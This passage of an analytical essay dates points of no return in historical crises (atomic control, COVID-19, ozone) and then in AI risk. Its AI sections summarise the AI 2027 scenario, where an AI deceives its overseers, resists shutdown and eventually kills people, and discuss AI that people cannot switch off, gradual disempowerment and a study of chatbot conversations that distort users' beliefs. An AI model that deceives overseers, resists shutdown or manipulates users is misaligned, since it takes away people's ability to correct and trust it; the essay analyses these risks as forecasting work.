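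The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. In another group of students, those who believed the British had won rated the importance of the officers learning caution after early defeats at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. The gap shrank only to 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and the gap was 8.7 points. These students were in much the same position as a historian who asks what a government should have expected.

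Attempts to replicate the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. But the bias has turned up in many other settings, so the doubt is mostly about how large and reliable it is in short stories like these.

Hindsight bias can distort a loss date in either direction. A historian who knows about the disaster finds the early warnings clear, and may conclude that people could have acted long before they had good reason to. Or the disaster may seem inevitable, so that the historian puts the loss date too early or decides that there was never a window. In Fischhoff's data, people who had read an ending gave it roughly double the odds. Suppose a well-informed official in 1969 gave a MIRV ban one chance in three, which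 makes the odds of failure 2 to 1. If knowing that the ban failed doubled the odds historians gave to failure, they would put them at 4 to 1 and give the ban only one chance in five.

Fischhoff compares reasoning back from a known outcome to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming in could have got lost. People who reason back from an imagined future can likewise miss the points where events could go differently.

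Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that telling people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. For dating a window, this means relying as far as possible on documents that people wrote before they knew the outcome. Later accounts are less reliable, and Meuer and Oeberst (2022) note that the bias appears even in Wikipedia articles. The House subcommittee's report is unusually good evidence because its members gave their reasons and an approximate date while both sides were still testing.

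### International control of atomic energy, 1946

Scientists and officials foresaw a nuclear arms race before the first bomb fell. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to talk to the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb before the weapon was ready. In June 1945, a group of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck warned that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. That September, Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary of war, proposed that the United States directly offer Moscow to stop making bombs if the Soviets and the British agreed to do the same.

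The first detailed plan came in March 1946, from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal. They thought inspection alone would fail, because the same mines and plants can supply a power station or a bomb. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous step, leaving only safer work to national governments. Its plants would be spread among many countries. If a government seized the ones on its territory, other governments would know what it intended and have time to respond.

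The financier Bernard Baruch presented a changed version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no country would be able to veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban the weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan went no further.

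The event date is 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The Franck group's guess of three or four years was about right, but the American government's official forecasters did much worse. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it, the CIA judged that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in the middle of 1953.

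Historians disagree about the loss date because they disagree about whether there was a window. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government was prepared to take the risks that the other required. If so, the action was in nobody's intervention set, and there is no loss date to find. Historians who are more critical of Washington argue that no one should have expected Stalin to accept Baruch's terms, under which the Soviet Union would have given up its veto and opened its territory while the United States kept its bombs. On this view, a better offer might have worked until late 1946.

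Evidence from the Soviet side has mostly weakened that case. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and seven months before the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, Stalin put a special committee in charge of building the bomb. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) draws on Soviet sources, saw little sign that Stalin would have given up on a bomb of his own. When the vote took place in New York, Soviet physicists had just started their first reactor.

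So if there was a window, it may have closed in August 1945, when the only proposals were a few memoranda, or as late as the vote sixteen months later. Even agreement at that vote would have left only 32 months before the Soviet test to ratify a treaty, survey the world's uranium and hand over the plants. This is the weakest of the four counterfactuals. Nobody made Stalin the kind of direct offer that Stimson had in mind, so there is no record of a refusal. There is also no agreed date for when the loss was discovered, because seventy years of research have not settled whether it was avoidable.

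### Three weeks in January 2020

The Chinese government closed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020 and imposed strict measures across the country to stop the spread of COVID-19. The question of what would have happened if it had acted sooner is easier to answer than the one about Stalin, because epidemics grow in a fairly regular way.

Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, built a model of 340 Chinese cities. In each city, people go from susceptible to exposed, then infectious, and finally recovered or isolated. Smartphone location data determine how many infected people travel between cities each day. The researchers started the simulated epidemic with five infected people on 1 December 2019, then added three kinds of measures on the dates they actually began: limits on travel between cities, faster detection and isolation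 of cases, and reduced contact between people.

With the measures on their real dates, the model produced about 114,000 cases in mainland China by 29 February. The researchers then moved all the measures one, two or three weeks earlier. The table below shows these shifts as weeks before the closing of Wuhan, along with what the public knew at the time. The ranges cover the middle half of the simulation results.

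| Measures begin | Change in cases by 29 February | Cities affected | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January (actual) | none | 308 | The virus spreads from person to person |
| 16 January | 66% fewer (50–82%) | 192 | It is a new coronavirus, and it has reached other countries |
| 9 January | 86% fewer (81–90%) | 130 | Chinese scientists have just announced a new coronavirus |
| 2 January | 95% fewer (93–97%) | 61 | Wuhan has 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia |

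Measures that came one, two or three weeks later would have led to about 3, 7 or 18 times as many cases. Each week earlier or later thus divides or multiplies the total by roughly 2.7, which means that cases were doubling about every five days.

These results follow almost directly from the assumed growth rate. One of the journal's referees said as much in the study's *Peer Review File* (2020), finding the benefits of acting earlier unsurprising. *China's Fight Against COVID-19* cites a model by Yang and colleagues in which a five-day delay would have tripled the epidemic. At that growth rate, acting a week earlier would have prevented nearly 80% of cases instead of 66%.

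The referee's more important point was that the benefit applies only to the first wave, unless the measures are permanent. An early lockdown leaves most people susceptible, so the virus can return when it ends. Lai and colleagues simulated only five months. They warned that their parameters came from people with symptoms and may miss many mild infections. They also warned that the weather or other unknown factors may have helped end the outbreak.

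The loss date depends on how large a reduction counts as success. It is about 16 January for cutting China's first wave by two thirds and about 2 January for cutting it by 95%. The event date is February, when the extra people fell ill, and the discovery date is early March, when the researchers first released their estimates. The model covers only mainland China, so it doesn't establish when it became too late to prevent the pandemic. That date may well be earlier than 2 January, because even the earliest start in the model leaves more than 5,000 cases in 61 cities.

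It is hard to imagine any government closing cities of millions on 2 January over 27 cases of pneumonia, before scientists had identified the virus or developed a test. Local officials could, however, have looked harder for cases. The Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates about a SARS-like illness on 30 December, but instead of listening to him, the police reprimanded him a few days later. Closing cities on 16 January is much more plausible, since Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people and closed Wuhan three days later.

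The lead time was short, since the epidemic peaked about a week after the measures began. Detection took longer. Early in the outbreak, an average of twelve days passed between a patient's first symptoms and a laboratory result. If cases double every five days, a twelve-day-old count includes less than a fifth of current cases.

### The ozone layer, a window that governments used

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a calculation about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth's surface from most of that light. Molina and Rowland had no measurements showing that the ozone layer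 was thinning.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They strengthened the Montreal agreement in 1990 and again in 1992, when industrial countries agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996.

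In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without the 1987 Montreal Protocol. They assumed that the use of CFCs and similar gases would have kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The chemistry is the firmest part of any of the four counterfactuals, but the assumption of steady growth is weak. Governments that saw 17% of the ozone layer disappear would probably have acted even without the treaty.

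Action on CFCs might still have come too late to avoid great harm. The main CFCs stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years, so the loss date for a collapse in 2065 would have come decades earlier. No particular year stands out as the last chance to act, since every year of emissions adds a little to damage that lasts for generations.

Governments used this window but had already missed a smaller one, the chance to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole. The hole began to form around 1980, and scientists discovered it in 1985. By then, even an immediate end to all CFC production would not have closed it for decades, and scientists now expect a full recovery only in the 2060s. Preventing it would probably have taken a worldwide halt within a few years of 1974, so the loss date is in the second half of the 1970s. It is doubtful that such a halt was achievable, since the only evidence was one disputed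 calculation and even the American ban on CFCs in spray cans took four years.

The Montreal Protocol was harder to achieve than it looks in hindsight. When the delegates signed it, scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole, and some blamed air currents or the solar cycle. The aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine came out two weeks later. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for a decade and did not support international limits until 1986.

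### Which windows people could see beforehand

People gave warnings in all four cases, but only the opponents of MIRVs could say roughly when their window would close, because it depended on a scheduled test programme. The Franck group forecast the date of a Soviet bomb well, but that date is little guide to how long an agreement stayed possible. That depended on what Stalin would accept, which nobody in Washington could have measured.

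The window for acting early against COVID-19 had nearly closed by the time the public knew why early action was necessary. If the Chinese government had imposed its measures on 20 January, the day it confirmed that the virus spread between people, there would have been about a third fewer cases, assuming the growth rate in the model by Lai and colleagues. Most of the reduction that an earlier start could have achieved required acting before that date.

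Knowing when the window would close was neither enough to get MIRVs banned nor necessary for agreeing the Montreal treaty. The people who could have stopped MIRVs wanted them, and some expected to be able to reverse the decision later. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes Foster assuring Congress in 1969 that the weapon was a hedge and could "become the subject of proper negotiations" if the Soviets did not defend their cities against missiles. In 1972 the two countries agreed to keep such defences very small, but both deployed MIRVs anyway. The delegates in Montreal instead started with a modest cut that they could tighten or relax as the science improved, so they did not need to know how much time was left.

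Four cases can't show how often people notice a window before it closes. Historians know about these because somebody wrote down a warning that came true. Windows that nobody noticed leave no record of that kind, and few people study warnings that turned out to be wrong. Even the best of these warnings was partly wrong. Opponents of MIRVs told the House subcommittee that once the missiles were in their silos, meaningful arms control would be close to impossible. Ten years later, American and Soviet negotiators avoided much of the problem by agreeing to count every missile of a type that had been flight-tested with MIRVs as if it carried them.

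## Working backward from an imagined failure

One way to find the MIRV opponents' deadline is to start from the future they feared, in which both countries have MIRVs in their silos, and work backward through production to the flight tests. The tests were the last stage that anyone could monitor without inspectors, so they were the last stage at which an agreement could have stopped the weapon.

People can apply the same reasoning to a loss that has not happened yet:

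1. Assume that the loss has happened, and describe it.
2. Write the history that led to it, one step at a time, from the loss back to the present.
3. Mark each step where a different choice would have changed the result, and name whoever would have had to make that choice.
4. Move to the earliest marked step that somebody could have recognised and changed at the time.
5. Repeat this with other histories, and keep the steps that recur.

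Working backward from an imagined failure produces a list of candidate points of no return but does not assign them probabilities. It draws on two older techniques: the premortem, which project teams use to find flaws in a plan, and backcasting, which planners use to connect a distant goal to the present.

### The premortem and the 30% claim

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). A team hears the plan for a project, and the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, especially ones that would normally be awkward to mention. They read these out in turn, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one military project, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would run badly on laptops in the field. The developers had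 a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

Klein, citing 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, wrote that people become 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome if they imagine that it has already happened. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the researchers found only that people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who imagined it might happen. Nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones could all be wrong.

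Telling a team that its project has failed makes the failure certain and puts it in the past. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington varied these separately. In their first experiment, certainty strongly affected how people explained an event, while it made little difference whether the event was in the past or the future. People gave longer explanations of events presented as certain, and more often described specific episodes. The exercise therefore seems to help mainly because people can no longer say that the failure might not happen, and much less because they are looking backward.

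### What later experiments found

Most later experiments measured confidence. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or wrote a critique, and a control group did none of these. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. However, lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident in the plan to begin with.

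Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared imagined failure with imagined success. They showed 53 students a plan for responding to a security breach at their university, which gave everyone five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and some did an unrelated task. Only those who imagined failure lost significantly more confidence in the plan than those who did the unrelated task. Imagined success was equally certain and also set in the past, so the failure itself must make people doubt a plan. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups that did a premortem together lost no more confidence than individuals.

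Gallop's experiment in *How to Catch a Black Swan* gives better evidence on the quality of the reasons. In teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a torpedo a fuse that goes off near its target instead of on contact. The plan came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks. Half the participants brainstormed and the other half did a premortem. Senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and more of the ones that the original planners had missed. The experiment covered only about twenty teams and one plan, but the results could be checked against what happened in a real project.

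Results from other tests are mostly similar. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes an experiment in which 111 auditors found more and better fraud risks with a premortem than by brainstorming. In field exercises with 52 army cadets, teams that did a premortem made fewer errors and took no longer than teams that used the standard military review. The premortem's advantage over simply imagining the worst case is less clear. In one comparison, with 72 people, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons, although of different kinds. In another, with 82 people, the premortem produced more.

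*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made them less confident, but also more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. This is the most awkward result for anyone looking for points of no return, because the search needs a list of steps that somebody could have changed. The procedure therefore requires a name next to each marked step.

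### Backcasting

Backcasting developed in the 1970s and 1980s, when energy and resource policy researchers began to describe a future thirty to fifty years away and work back to the present. They usually chose a future they wanted. The method also works for a future people want to avoid, but the planner then looks for the steps that would lead to it so that they can be prevented.

According to *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016), practitioners had recommended planning backward for decades before anyone tested it. In the first of the paper's four experiments, 232 students imagined it was 2 p.m. and they had a dinner date at 8. Some planned their preparations backward from 8, some forward from 2, and some in any order they liked. Those who planned backward expected to be ready later than the others. The other three experiments gave the same result. The fourth also recorded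 when people actually finished a task, and the backward planners' predictions were less optimistic. They may have thought more about interruptions and other demands on their time.

This kind of optimism is dangerous near a point of no return. If a treaty takes two years longer than its supporters expect, their last chance to start work on it comes two years earlier than they think. But getting ready for a date is very different from negotiating a treaty, and none of these experiments tested whether people can find the last day on which an outcome can still be avoided.

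### The branch point in AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI could surpass humans within a few years. They wrote it forward in time, but its two endings split at a single decision, so one step is already clearly marked.

In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Kokotajlo described a decision that a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has to make. By the third quarter of 2027, OpenBrain has fully automated its AI research. Copies of its best system, Agent-4, run experiments and manage one another while the human staff watch the metrics improve. OpenBrain trained its systems by grading how impressive their research was. It added some training in honesty, but its staff could correct only the lies they caught. The systems learned to succeed at research and to appear good, which is not what OpenBrain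 wanted. When some researchers find signs that the AIs may be deceiving them, the company has to choose between an easy fix and a more thorough one.

In the race ending, OpenBrain chooses the easy fix because a Chinese competitor is close behind. The fix removes the warning signs but doesn't change Agent-4's goals, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves those goals. People give the successor more and more power until it no longer needs them, and then it kills them.

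In the slowdown ending, the committee that oversees OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. Researchers confirm that Agent-4 doesn't have the goals they intended, shut it down, and build a series of safer systems whose reasoning they can follow. The last of these, Safer-4, is superintelligent and does what its overseers want.

The race ending mainly requires that fear of a rival outweighs an ambiguous warning, and that no clearer warning comes in time. The slowdown ending requires much more:

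- The researchers have to catch Agent-4, and the committee has to believe them.
- Agent-4 has to be unable to prevent its own shutdown.
- The researchers have to solve in months a problem that nobody has solved in years.
- OpenBrain has to stay ahead of its competitors in the meantime.

*AI 2027* says this ending was harder to write because the aim was to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. It doesn't endorse many of the actions in the ending and calls the ending's technical assumptions optimistic. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that it was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. He preferred international agreements, with technology to track AI chips and monitor what they are doing, and laws that make companies disclose what their systems can do. Governments would have to start on these well before any company reached the branch point.

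### The vote or the budget

One reader argued that the point of no return in the race ending comes earlier, when the overseers declare Agent-4 innocent, because after that nobody can both discover the problem and act on it. The reader added that if nobody had ever caught Agent-4, the point of no return would have come with the earlier decisions that let it become misaligned unnoticed, such as using too little computing power for alignment checks.

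Both dates can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that generous spending on checks would give a 70% chance of a good outcome, but OpenBrain decides against it. Its researchers then have a 50% chance of catching Agent-4. If they do, the committee has a 50% chance of choosing the thorough fix, which works 60% of the time, over the easy fix, which never works. The chance of a good outcome after the spending decision is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15%.

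If a bad outcome is worth nothing, the spending decision destroys 79% of the future's expected value, which counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss. If the researchers catch Agent-4, the chance of a good outcome rises to 30%, and the committee can raise it to 60% by choosing the thorough fix. The committee's vote is then the last chance to prevent the loss. If the researchers don't catch Agent-4, there is no vote, and the spending decision was the last chance. The managers who set the budget can't know whether Agent-4 will be caught, so they should treat their own decision as the deadline.

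Another proposal in the same discussion was to date the loss to when people no longer want to turn AI systems off, because the economy, the armed forces or their own relationships depend on them. On this view, that probably happens before the systems can prevent a shutdown. One participant thought it had already happened. Another objected that the political will to act comes and goes, so its absence today proves little. The proposer answered that eventually there could be no independent will to govern AI left. The race ending contains a version of this, since the committee decides to keep Agent-4 running while it could still turn the system off.

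### What the authors have changed

By May 2025, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was more likely than 2027, and by September his median forecast was 2029. One reason was a study in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the coding assistants of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. A later forecast changes the date of the branch point but not its place in the story, because the decision comes when a company has automated its research and finds signs of deception.

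AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes two other changes that affect the branch point. OpenBrain has two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only one month behind it at the start of 2027, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. A reader of the original scenario had raised the point about resistance, and one author called it a good objection. The author had kept the story as it was because Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, and the committee might lock the shared memory before Agent-4 learned of the decision.

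If competitors are a month behind, a company that pauses for three months for a thorough fix loses its lead. Its overseers can then no longer prevent the outcome alone, and a government or several companies acting together would have to do it. If Agent-4 can resist a shutdown, the last chance to shut it down comes before it gains that ability, which may be before anyone has a reason to hold a vote. With either change, the vote in *AI 2027* looks like a late and unreliable chance to prevent the loss.

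### How imagined histories mislead

A detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that American-Soviet relations would then be broken off. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, even though an invasion is only one of the ways relations could break down. An imagined history of ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, has a probability of about 11%.

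Explaining how something could happen also tends to make it seem more likely to the person explaining it. Considering other outcomes can reduce this effect, but only if they are fairly easy to imagine. Johnson (2022), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, argues that people rely on stories when they can't list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. This is the case for most existential risks, so it would be hard to avoid stories altogether. Giving each story a rough probability still helps keep the most gripping ones from dominating the list.

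For example, suppose a dramatic history has a probability of 1%, and changing one of its steps would prevent the loss nine times out of ten. Changing that step lowers the total risk by 0.9 percentage points. Suppose also that two duller histories, with probabilities of 10% and 4%, share a step, and changing it would prevent the loss only one time in five. Changing the shared step lowers the total risk by 2.8 points, about three times as much, but few people would choose it after reading all three histories.

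A step that recurs in several imagined histories is good evidence only if the histories are reasonably independent. In *Prototypical prospection*, Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012) asked 73 people to describe three past or three future occasions of ordering pizza. On a nine-point scale of how alike the three were, people describing future orders gave an average rating of 6.6, compared with 5.4 for past orders. The future orders were also closer to what people considered typical. If people use a template to imagine even their next three pizza orders, three catastrophes imagined by one person will probably have a lot in common too.

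In Kokotajlo's 2020 essay, a lack of earlier safety research contributes to the loss in the story of the AI in its box and in the one about AIs spreading through the economy, but not in the one about persuasion tools. It also contributes in *AI 2027*, which makes three stories out of four, but he wrote or co-wrote all of them, so the count mostly reflects his own beliefs. Similarly, the fact that *AI 2027* has two endings doesn't mean they are equally likely. Histories written independently by people who disagree with one another would be better evidence.

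### When to stop going back

Every cause has earlier causes, and Davis's objection to Kokotajlo shows where they can lead: from OpenAI back to Wiener, to Babbage and to ancient Greece. Somebody making a plan today can ignore everything before today, but this only moves the problem. Almost any later loss would be slightly less likely if people did something about it this afternoon, so a search for the earliest useful step would always end at the present. The search needs a rule for when to stop:

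An analyst works backward from the imagined failure to the earliest step that somebody could have recognised as important beforehand, that a particular group could have changed, and that would have made a large difference in several of the imagined histories.

The test of foresight has to count the warnings that came to nothing, which hindsight bias makes easy to forget. *Hindsight bias* gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the seals, but to prevent the accident without hindsight, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals. Closing Wuhan on 2 January 2020 fails the test for the same reason. Looking harder for further cases passes, because health officials could do that for every cluster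 of unexplained pneumonia.

A step passes the test of change only if it identifies a group and an action that the group knew how to take. "The committee could have shut down Agent-4" meets this requirement if Agent-4 could not resist, but "Humanity should have cooperated" identifies no such group or action.

The size of the difference depends on what would have happened instead. If one company had never existed, another might have built the same system a year later, so removing the company may change only who builds the system. The writer therefore has to continue the history after changing the step and see whether the loss still happens another way. The writer should also choose how large a difference counts as large and state it as a number, such as a fall of ten percentage points in the chance of the loss. A step has to meet this threshold in histories by several people, because a single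 author can make any step decisive.

In *AI 2027*, both the vote and the spending decision pass the tests of foresight and change. The spending decision ranks higher under the rule because it comes earlier and still matters if nobody catches Agent-4. Further back, research on detecting deception in AI systems may also pass, since money for checks is of little use if nobody knows how to do them. The founding of OpenAI is doubtful, because other companies were already trying to build the same technology. Babbage's invention fails the test of foresight, because nobody in 1837 could have known where it would lead.

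## Which steps could remove most future options, and how to test whether they are reversible

Working backward from imagined failures gives a list of steps that could matter, but some of them would be easy to undo. For a point of no return, the group in question must be unable to undo the step at a price it can pay. Failure to recover by some date does not prove this. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, anyone who calls a loss irreversible has to explain why the realistic ways back would stay closed. Five questions help to find out whether there is such an explanation:

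1. What blocks the way back? The obstacle may be physical, such as an organism that has spread across a continent, or political, such as a government that refuses to negotiate.
2. Who would have to act to reverse the step?
3. Would they want to?
4. How does the cost of reversal grow with time?
5. Does a small early step make the large one likely? If it does, the small step may be the real deadline.

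Railway gauges, the distances between the rails, are an easy case to practise on. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses them to illustrate how coordination, sunk costs and routine make a choice hard to reverse. Before the Civil War, American railways had more than twenty incompatible gauges. A company could physically move a rail a few inches, but no company wanted to unless its neighbours did too. The cost of switching grew with every mile of track, and each new line tended to copy the gauge of the line it joined. Yet the only serious obstacle was the lack of an agreement. In 1886, once the railways of the American South had agreed on a date, their workers moved a rail on some 11,500 miles of track in about two days.

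The answers to the questions also help estimate the loss date. Suppose that undoing a step costs $1 billion today and twice as much every year. A group that can raise $20 billion could afford to undo the step for a little over four years.

### AI that people cannot switch off, or will not

The online essay *AI timelines and points of no return* distinguishes two ways of losing control over AI. At the "hard" point of no return, AI systems become able to stop people from turning them off. At the "soft" point, people could still turn them off but no longer want to, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. In the essay's view, the soft point is about as difficult to reverse as the hard one.

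At the hard point, the obstacle to shutting down an AI is physical. An off switch works well when a model runs on known machines. Sienicki and Sienicki say it may not be enough if the activity spans several systems and organisations, if essential services rely on it, or if other people and machines have already acted on its outputs. Operators and governments would have to cut off all of it at once. They would want to do so as soon as they understood the danger, so the loss date could precede the event by however long the AI had hidden its abilities, perhaps months or years. A shutdown would also do more harm with every hospital and power grid that came to depend on the AI. A small early step towards this point would be to let a system copy itself to new machines without asking. The best way to recover control is to keep a list of where powerful systems run and to practise shutting them down.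 The argument is sound but conditional, since many such scenarios need abilities that, as Sienicki and Sienicki say, nobody has yet demonstrated.

A soft point of no return depends on whether people would want to go back. A participant in the discussion of the essay suggested that political will might return if China's leader decided that superintelligence had to be stopped and threatened war over it, or if voters who had lost their jobs elected governments hostile to AI. Identifying a soft point of no return therefore requires a reason to think that political will would never return.

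One possible reason is that people like AI that weakens them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, so many users missed it that the company brought it back for paying customers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same tendency in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI, Claude. They used privacy-preserving software to find exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written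 for them. The rise could be due to a change in who gave ratings over the year. Enjoying a flattering conversation is also much less extreme than refusing to let a government switch AI off.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how a whole society could reach the soft point without anybody choosing it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose to companies that don't, and wages stop being households' main source of money. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as some oil-rich states already show, and AI soldiers and police would not refuse to fire on a crowd.

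Fixing one problem can worsen another. If the government replaces lost wages with benefits, people come to depend on it for income when it no longer depends on their taxes. Companies can also spend their AI profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. People might be richer than ever while this happens, and only later find that they can't afford land or energy because AI companies outbid them. The point of no return could then come decades before anyone goes hungry.

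Estimates of how long institutions have before they can no longer recover are little better than guesses. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated institutions that lose expertise each time a crisis diverts their staff and money. The simulated institutions passed the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if they had procedures for contesting AI decisions. These figures depend on rates of decay that nobody has measured.

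Jedlička objects that such scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that makes them better. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The people whose jobs are now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Countries also differ, so the European Union might cushion the loss of jobs while the United States does not, and a loss everywhere at once is less likely. This is good evidence that many people would want to go back, but weaker evidence that they could, since the nineteenth-century machine-breakers failed to get rid of the machines. Those workers could also still withhold their labour, which would no longer be worth much in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

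Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene. They suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such rules to work only temporarily, because the more profit a rule forbids, the more companies will try to get round it, and a country that adopts it alone will fall behind. The best way to reverse course is therefore an agreement among the leading countries while their governments still depend on their citizens. The individual mechanisms have historical precedents, but the claim that they would combine into a permanent loss remains untested.

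### Skills that people stop practising

Dependence could become a physical obstacle if people forgot how to do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two linked equations. The one for skill is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work that people hand over to AI. The α term represents learning, which depends on how much work people still do themselves (1 − D) and builds on the skill they already have. The β term represents forgetting. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows people to relearn from zero skill. In the other equation, D rises whenever the AI's ability, K, exceeds H, and it rises faster if other people are delegating too.

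The researchers estimate K by dividing an AI's scores on professional tests by those of human experts. In simulations with 100 people, average skill stays above 0.80 as long as K is below 0.80. It settles at 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 when K is 0.90 and 0.05 when K is 0.95. Skill falls most steeply when K is about 0.85, and this point stays between 0.82 and 0.92 when the researchers vary their assumptions. GPT-4 reached an estimated K of 0.86 in March 2023, so the loss date in this model may have passed almost as soon as people began to use GPT-4.

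The rates of forgetting come from measurements. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 17% worse on later exams without it, and doctors who had used AI for twelve weeks to find growths in the bowel found 21% fewer when they worked without it. But Park and colleagues say this evidence supports only the rates, not the threshold, which follows from the form of the equations and which they call a hypothesis.

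Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible also needs qualifying. They write that a society that had delegated for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover. If people gave up AI entirely (D = 0), skill would climb from nothing to half its maximum in about 4.6/α years, where α is the learning rate. Their best fit to school mathematics scores in 15 countries gives an α of 0.013 a year, which implies a recovery of about 350 years. An α of 0.1 would cut that to 46 years. In the same fit, however, the forgetting rate β is 0.004, so ten years of complete delegation would lower skill by only 4%. Getting both a collapse in ten years and a recovery over centuries requires combining the fast forgetting of some skills with the slow learning of others.

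Regular practice without AI is the best way to keep or recover skill, and it works much better if it starts before the skill is lost. With K at 0.90, one day in five without AI raises the final skill level from 0.16 to 0.31, and two days in five raise it to 0.53. American aviation regulators already advise airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when the workload is low.

### A small group that rules through AI

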